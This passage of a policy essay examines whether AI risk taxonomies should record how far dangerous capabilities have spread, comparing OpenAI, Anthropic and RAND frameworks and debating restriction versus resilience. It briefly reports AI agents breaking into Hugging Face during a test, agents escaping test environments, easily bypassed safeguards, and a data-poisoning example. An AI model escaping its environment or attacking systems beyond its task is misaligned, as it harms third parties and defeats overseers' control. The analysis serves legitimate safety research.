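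The thresholds for cyberattacks depend less on the user. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the Critical level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Leaving out the user's skill makes sense if the model does nearly all the work, but then the number of people who can use the model matters even more, and the threshold does not measure that.

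In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" working on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model would require stronger safeguards than the company's existing standard.

A model is likely to become useful to a novice before it becomes useful to a state's weapons scientists, who already know most of the information it could provide. This order is likely even if states get the technology first, because these thresholds measure whom a model could help if they had access, not who has access. A model that has never left its developer's computers could be above the novice threshold even though no novice can use it.

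The companies also have to decide what to compare a model with. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices relative to the tools available in 2021. Suppose 2 per cent of novices could complete a dangerous task with those tools and 10 per cent could do so with a new model. The model adds eight percentage points to the 2021 baseline. But if a rival's free model already gets novices to 9 per cent, the new one adds only one point to what they could do anyway. If only this second comparison were used and ten companies in turn each released a model one point better than the last, every release would look minor, even though together they added ten points.

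OpenAI and Anthropic both take some account of what their rivals do. The news article *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it might change its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version in 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's regular risk reports should also cover models that are dangerous in absolute terms but add little to the danger from competitors' models. These provisions respond to diffusion more directly than the rest of either policy, though they concern other developers and not the number of users.

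The thresholds change too, mainly because models have improved. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, language models were essentially chat programs when the company wrote its first policy in 2023, and new abilities such as running code have brought new risks. Anthropic committed in 2025 to re-evaluating its thresholds, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to those for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI announced the same month that it was rewriting its framework. Models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

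### Attackers by resources

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on preventing the theft of AI models, sorts attackers by their resources into five classes: amateurs, professional hackers looking for opportunities, criminal syndicates and insiders, the standard operations of leading state-level hacking organizations, and the top-priority operations of the strongest ones. Each class has a corresponding security level, from SL1 to SL5. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's third policy refers to SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, which also call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

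These classes fit the stages of diffusion better than "human" or "malicious user" does, because they separate a person with few resources from a powerful government. But they describe who might be able to steal a particular model. A security level can indicate which thieves could succeed, but not whether any have, and it no longer matters once the developer publishes the weights.

Anthropic similarly distinguishes between attackers when it tests whether people can get round its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contrasts the hundreds of people who had looked for weaknesses in return for rewards with state-sponsored attackers who could assign large teams to the task. In February 2026, the company therefore set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all those participants combined, and it recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. The page keeps the original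 wording with its dates, so readers can see what changed and when, which published taxonomies usually don't allow.

### Proposals to replace fixed labels

Some researchers argued in 2026 that an AI risk should not be described with a fixed label. Jackson and colleagues treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. The harm also depends on how attackers behave and how vulnerable their targets are, so a high score on a hacking test is not enough to establish how much damage will follow.

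One set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks estimates four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the harm done. These models can account for diffusion directly, through the number of attackers. Suppose, as an illustration, that 100 people can carry out an attack, each tries twice a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If someone then publishes the AI model and 10,000 less skilled people each try twice a year with a 1 per cent success rate, the expected damage from their attacks is $200 million a year, although the AI model is no more capable than before.

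Most such calculations still describe a likely attack against an assumed defence at one moment. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers could attach dates to parts of a calculation or include the defenders' responses, but every addition brings more numbers to estimate. Going from five quantities to ten, for example, raises the number of possible pairwise correlations from ten to 45. The alternative is to keep each model simple and replace it often, but participants in the workshop behind the paper doubted that the field had the resources to keep up. They also expected it to become harder to measure how attackers perform without AI, which would make a fixed baseline such as OpenAI's harder to use.

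Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) also object to fixed labels for actors. Their survey of AI and critical infrastructure, *SoK*, accepts that labels such as "nation-state", "criminal" and "hacktivist" help people set priorities, but argues that they don't reflect how AI changes what each actor can do. It instead classifies five kinds of change: new capabilities for attackers and defenders, new ways into a system, the spread of failures between systems, the loss of effective control, and strain on organizations' ability to respond.

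In their example, an attacker tampers with a document that an electricity company's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe action, a hurried operator accepts it, and other software reuses the false information. The term "data poisoning" would describe how the attack began but not why it endangered the whole grid.

Diffusion belongs mainly to the first kind of change. Thapa and colleagues find that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs at several steps, though the attacker still needs access to the target and good judgement. This fits the idea that the hardest remaining step limits who can succeed. Of their sources, 157 cover new capabilities and only 23 cover failures spreading between systems. Their scheme can record that the pool of attackers is growing, but not how large it was on a given date.

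The World Internet Conference recommends reassessing risks regularly as capabilities and evidence change, mainly to adjust which ones get attention first. Its definition of frontier AI is a frontier target in Toner's sense, because it covers whatever is at the frontier of capability and sets no fixed threshold. A capability could drop out of that definition when better models appear, at the same time as it becomes cheap enough for individuals.

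The schemes differ most in how they treat actors and revision:

| Scheme | Cause | Actor | Time | Revision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Human or AI, intended or not | No classes of human | Before or after deployment | Team adds new documents |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Misuse, malfunction or systemic | Malicious users of any size | None in the categories | New editions |
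| Hendrycks and colleagues | Four sources | Malicious users, competitors, organizations and AI systems | None | None |
| Critch and Russell | Accountability for the harm | Criminals separate from states | None | None |
| Clare | Misalignment, misuse or systemic | No classes | Training, deployment, social diffusion | None |
| OpenAI | Level of capability | Novices, for biology and chemistry | Comparison with 2021 tools | Company revises it, and may respond to rivals |
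| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Level of capability | State programmes, for one threshold | Dated versions | Commitment to re-evaluate thresholds |
| RAND | Theft of a model | Five classes by resources | None | None |
| Jackson and colleagues | Path from capability to harm | Number of attackers | Dates possible, but costly | Frequent updates or new models |
| Thapa and colleagues | Five kinds of change | A growing pool of attackers | Direction of change, without dates | Left to future research |

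## Should AI risk taxonomies record the stage of diffusion?

A risk taxonomy could keep its existing categories and add a stage index, which would record whether each dangerous capability has spread to a few powerful actors, to many institutions, or to individuals and small groups by a given date. For AI that can attack software on its own, the entry would have been "a few powerful actors" when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it would have needed changing once people could download GLM-5.3.

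### The case for a stage index

An assessment of who has a capability can go out of date quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) cites estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that 29 organizations have since trained 56 models with more compute. A taxonomy that correctly recorded models of that size as belonging to only one company in 2020 would have been badly wrong by 2024.

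The people who can prevent the harm also change. While a single company holds a model, its managers decide who may use it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, describe the leading AI laboratories as powerful actors whose decisions about releasing models can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. After a company publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or make anyone install a corrected version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that much of the risk management then passes to users and to the communities that build on the model. A taxonomy that labels the risk "misuse" would use the same label before and after publication, even though different people could act to prevent it.

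The right remedy may also depend on who holds the technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter rivals from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage those projects. They consider "rogue actors" too unpredictable to deter, and recommend keeping dangerous capabilities away from them instead. If they are right, an official who knows only that a hazard is "AI-enabled cyberattack" cannot choose between these remedies.

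However, this argument is a better reason to record who holds a capability than to sort the holders into three stages. Hendrycks and his co-authors count small pariah states as rogue actors, along with terrorist groups. An index based on how far a capability has spread would put a pariah state in the first stage with the superpowers, and so suggest what they would consider the wrong remedy.

### The case against

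An engineer who leaves a test environment connected to the internet makes the same mistake whether two companies have the technology or two thousand, and a criminal who steals data for money has the same motive. If a category is meant to record why a harm happened, it doesn't need to change as the technology spreads. Diffusion affects how often the harm happens and who can cause it, and a taxonomy can record both without renaming the cause.

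The stages also overlap, because states and laboratories don't lose a capability when individuals gain it. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of people who might exploit an open-weight model:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published tricks for getting round safeguards
- skilled developers, who can retrain a model on one machine
- professional teams, who can rebuild the whole system around it
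- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and computing power are comparable to the original developer's

Publishing the weights makes the model available to all four kinds of holder at once. These holders also help one another. For example, a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered model, giving ordinary users a dangerous version they could not have made. A single entry such as "individuals" would record only the weakest holders and leave out the others, including the team that supplied the dangerous version.

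Counting the holders is difficult too. Someone may download a model and never run it, or run one copy for thousands of customers, and the developer usually sees neither. Tse and colleagues also point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so they expect well-resourced attackers to pose most of the misuse risk at the frontier. It is therefore unclear whether GLM-5.3 belongs at the last stage, since anyone may download it but far fewer people can use it well.

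An index could also encourage officials to wait. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing security measures mainly on what AI systems have been shown to do rather than on how widely people use them, because being caught unprepared is much worse than preparing too early. This matters particularly for open weights, because a company that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. The most important decision therefore comes while the index still reads "a few powerful actors", and an official who treated that entry as a reason to wait would miss the chance to act.

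Loss of control fits the index worst. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways it could happen. People might hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back, someone might deliberately release a dangerous agent, or automated AI research might accidentally outrun its safeguards. More holders make a deliberate release more likely, but a single laboratory could cause the research accident. The gradual handover depends on how many institutions rely on AI, not on how many could misuse it.

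Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence so far, but it doesn't show that publication has no effect. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that only OpenAI had, and nobody knows how often similar agents would escape if they were run by many developers who were less careful.

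### Categories that already overlap

Some of these difficulties exist even if AI doesn't spread. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) made this complaint about the usual categories in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. He argued that most existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because other people would bear much of the harm.

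He thinks calling the result an accident makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better. Calling it misuse suggests that someone wants to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

Several readers disagreed with him about the word "accident". John Wentworth wrote that he associates it with painfully obvious risks that nobody dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas to him "structural" suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its operators' wishes from one whose operators wanted that outcome, because newcomers tend to assume that people are worried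 about the operators.

These replies are right that an accident can be someone's fault, but they are a weaker objection to Krueger's main point. He clarified in an addition to the post that he objects to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. Byrnes agreed and gave an example in which two countries use advanced AI in a war, each system does what its generals want, and the fighting kills everyone. Neither side's AI malfunctions, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse.

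Other cases fit both the accident and misuse categories. Rob Bensinger considered a would-be dictator who loses control of the AI that was supposed to put him in power. Bensinger would call this an accident, since the man's intentions make no difference if he can't control the system. Someone trying to keep AI away from would-be dictators would have good reason to classify it as misuse.

A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing a finer scale from law: intent, oblique intent (harm as a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance of harm the person should have known about) and true accident (harm the person could not have been expected to foresee). This scale addresses much of Krueger's complaint because it separates reckless companies from unlucky ones.

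But to classify an incident as reckless or negligent, a coder needs to know what people knew. Before the attack on Hugging Face, some people at OpenAI knew more than others about what the agents were doing, so the classification may depend on whose knowledge the coder attributes to the company.

A commenter called zeshen defended the old categories on practical grounds, using guns as an example. If an actor kills someone with a real gun that he mistook for a prop, the remedy is better safety procedures. The remedy for a school shooting is better laws and security, and the remedy for a war is better international relations. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns.

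Another weakness of the gun example is that each case has a different cause and a different holder (a film crew, an individual and an army), so it can't show which of the two determines the remedy. Changing one at a time suggests that both matter. An army that shoots someone by mistake needs better safety procedures, much as the film crew does. A school shooting and a war are both deliberate, but their remedies differ because individuals and governments respond to different things. This is a reason to record the cause and the holder separately.

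### One capability under three schemes

Consider how a taxonomy might handle an AI system that finds and exploits software flaws unaided. There are at least three ways to do it:

- **One fixed category.** The editors file the capability under "misuse" and leave it there.
- **A category that changes by stage.** They call it a structural risk while a few powerful actors have it, an accident risk when many institutions do, and a misuse risk once individuals can use it.
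- **A fixed cause with dated fields.** They record the cause of each harm once, and keep separate, dated entries for who acted and who had access.

For 2026, a short record under the last scheme might look like this:

| Date | Who had access | Event | Actor | Cause of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic and selected organizations | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | None | None |
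| July | OpenAI, for the unreleased model | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI, during a test | Unintended behaviour |
| Late September | Anyone able to download and run GLM-5.3 | Anthropic reports that the model can build complete attacks | None | None |

If the editors gave each capability one fixed category, the attack on Hugging Face would count as misuse, although no person wanted it. They could add an accident entry for the same capability, but it would then have two categories.

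If a capability's category changed with the stage of diffusion, the editors would file the July attack under structural risk, because only a few companies had models that good. In September they would move the capability to misuse. They would then have to either relabel the July attack, which would make the record less accurate, or leave it under a different heading from later attacks of the same kind.

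Changing what a category covers as a technology spreads can also create false trends in the data. Suppose a database receives 40 reports of AI break-ins before a capability reaches individuals and 40 afterwards, with 20 deliberate break-ins in each period. If the editors file all the early reports under structural risk and all the later ones under misuse, recorded misuse rises from zero to 40, even though the number of deliberate break-ins hasn't changed. Anyone testing the three-stage sequence against this database would find strong support for it, because the editors had built the sequence into the labels.

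Agreement between coders is harder to compare, because there seem to be no published measurements for schemes like these. A fixed category would probably produce high agreement, but some of it could be chance. If nine out of ten cases belong under misuse and two coders assign labels at random in that proportion, they will still agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

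κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, agreement of 82 per cent gives a kappa of zero, and 91 per cent gives 0.5, where 1 would be perfect.

More fields give coders more opportunities to disagree. If two coders agree 90 per cent of the time on each of three fields, and their disagreements are independent, they will produce identical records 73 per cent of the time. But the editors can see which field they disagreed on. Coders should easily agree on the date a company published a model's weights, but they will find it harder to agree on whether an ordinary person could use the model for an attack. If the category itself changes as the technology spreads, coders have to settle that harder question before they can assign any label.

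| Scheme | Stability | Agreement between coders | Usefulness for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed category | High | Probably high, though partly by chance | Low, because it omits who can attack |
| Category changes by stage | Low, because old and new counts don't match | Probably the lowest | Moderate, because it draws attention to new holders but away from old ones |
| Fixed cause, dated actor and access | High for causes, while access changes as intended | Different for each field | Highest, if someone keeps it up to date |

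The dated fields are the best of the three, mainly because they can show that a capability has spread without implying that every earlier danger has turned into misuse. They also take the most work to maintain, and even basic measurements are missing. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, finds that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend computers, or to track how those abilities change.

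The closest working example is the framework by Tse and colleagues, written jointly by the Chinese AI safety organization Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3. It separately considers where people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer then decides whether to publish the weights, restrict or stage the release, or suspend it. The same model could therefore become acceptable or unacceptable as society's defences change.

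However, the framework requires an overall judgement and sets no separate test for each of the four. Two reviewers could agree on all of them and still reach different decisions about release. Z.AI also has an interest in the result. The framework gives GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release, because security partners tested the model before the company published its weights. Anthropic still found the model's safeguards easy to bypass.

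A field for society's defences would be hard to fill in. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which tries to measure resilience, describes a tension between preserving a system through a shock and changing it to cope better. A hospital, for example, could count as resilient either for keeping its old network running during an attack or for replacing it with a safer one. It may be better to leave resilience to a separate assessment and limit the taxonomy to facts that editors can date.

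### Restriction, delay and resilience

Recording who has access to a capability is useful only if it could change a decision. The dispute over how to prevent AI misuse is a good test of whether it could, because the participants disagree partly about what to do as a capability spreads.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop dangerous capabilities from reaching terrorists at all. They would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards and identity checks on models the public can use. They argue that a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but that governments should limit it if it helps attackers more and could cause catastrophic harm. They consider it debatable whether to limit technologies that favour attackers but could cause only local harm.

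They think AI favours attackers in both biology and attacks on critical infrastructure. A cure usually takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Power and water companies may leave software flaws unrepaired for years or decades because they can't interrupt service or the software's maker has gone out of business.

They don't expect to keep models from the most capable governments. They argue that this level of security would drive foreign researchers out of American companies and take years to achieve. They would settle for protection against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, along with an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

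The best reply is Toner's point that any fixed level of capability becomes cheaper to reach, so the authorities would have to watch more and more people. As their main evidence for controlling chips, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its test results. This suggests that compute matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that a particular capability will always need the same amount, and falling training costs suggest that it won't. Their case for a ban on publishing weights is stronger, because it would at least prevent a release that nobody could reverse.

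Toner would use restriction only to gain time. Her adaptation buffer is the time between when defenders can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting the capability sooner or by delaying wide access. If tests give three months' warning of a new capability and open models match it five months after it appears, defenders have eight months to prepare. Three more months of warning would help them as much as three more months of delay.

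She suggests using the time to help critical infrastructure operators prepare, put the newest AI into defensive software, and plan for recovery. In biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. She presents these as sketches and says she is not an expert in either field.

Deciding when a buffer has started can be hard. Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, and cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. The randomized trial of laboratory novices found no clear benefit from models available in mid-2025, so she may have dated the start too early. Preparing too early would waste little, since stockpiles and better vaccines also help in a natural pandemic.

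A buffer that is too short is a more serious problem. A five-month buffer is long enough if operators need four months to repair their systems, but it covers only about 8 per cent of the time if they need five years. Toner admits that the necessary changes might be too hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. She still prefers this approach to clamping down on access, but does not promise that it will work.

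Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan prioritize resilience in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. Withholding capabilities for longer would require controls on open-weight models and even on paid access, probably through government licences. They call such measures extraordinary to the extent that they act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who are not directly responsible, or bypass normal lawmaking.

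The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case is a good warning about the harm overreaction can do, but it favours the argument against controls because encryption mainly protects people.

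Kapoor and Narayanan would instead test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, tighten the screening of DNA orders, and pay people who report flaws. These measures work against attacks from any source. A policy that relies on restriction could fail all at once if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

The main problem with this position is that many of these defences don't exist yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current resilience efforts uneven and largely untested. The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term. With AI, an attacker can find a flaw and write an attack in fewer steps, while defenders still have to check warnings, coordinate several teams and make repairs across complicated systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, because it needs many agencies to cooperate.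 They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run, which brings them closer to Toner than their criticism of nonproliferation suggests.

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish defences that change which capabilities exist and who gets them from defences that reduce the harm without changing either. They call the second kind adaptation and divide it into three parts, which they illustrate with the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff.

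- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company could make its employees' contact details more difficult to find.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff and limit who can open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** reduces the damage afterwards. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't trust what he has stolen.

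Several modest measures can together reduce expected damage substantially. If expected damage is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success, reducing each of these three factors by 30 per cent leaves about 34 per cent of the original damage.

But societies often adapt slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after people understood its dangers. They also warn that some harms might become permanent before institutions respond. They therefore propose adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, not a replacement.

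### When the stage matters to a decision

The best response to AI that attacks software depends on who has access to it. While only a few companies have such a system, they can guard the weights, check their customers and let defenders use it first. After someone publishes a model with the same ability, identity checks at those companies no longer keep that ability away from attackers. Spending on repairs, backup systems and recovery plans would then do more good, although the checks would still be worthwhile for newer, more capable models. Officials could use a dated entry in the taxonomy to decide when to shift their effort.

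Many other decisions would stay the same. Repairing a known flaw is useful at every stage, because governments, criminals and AI agents that have escaped their test environments could all exploit it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, analyses accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment separately but recommends resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks. Someone who accepts that approach has less use for a stage index, except to decide which defences are most urgent.

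The index would help least with loss of control. Toner leaves loss of control out of her argument because people have long experience of dangerous tools reaching bad actors but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves. Some measures that Bernardi and colleagues suggest, such as human approval for high-stakes decisions and audits of the systems that make them, would be just as necessary if only one company had the technology.

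A record of access also can't show whether a capability favours attackers. Hendrycks and Kapoor could agree on when a model became available to everyone and still disagree about whether releasing it was a mistake. Learning that individuals can now make an engineered pathogen with no treatment would help little, because the useful decisions would have come earlier.

Past entries could still inform those earlier decisions. If the record showed that software capabilities had repeatedly reached open-weight models within about five months, a government wanting to hold back the next one for two years would have to explain why its restriction would last so much longer.
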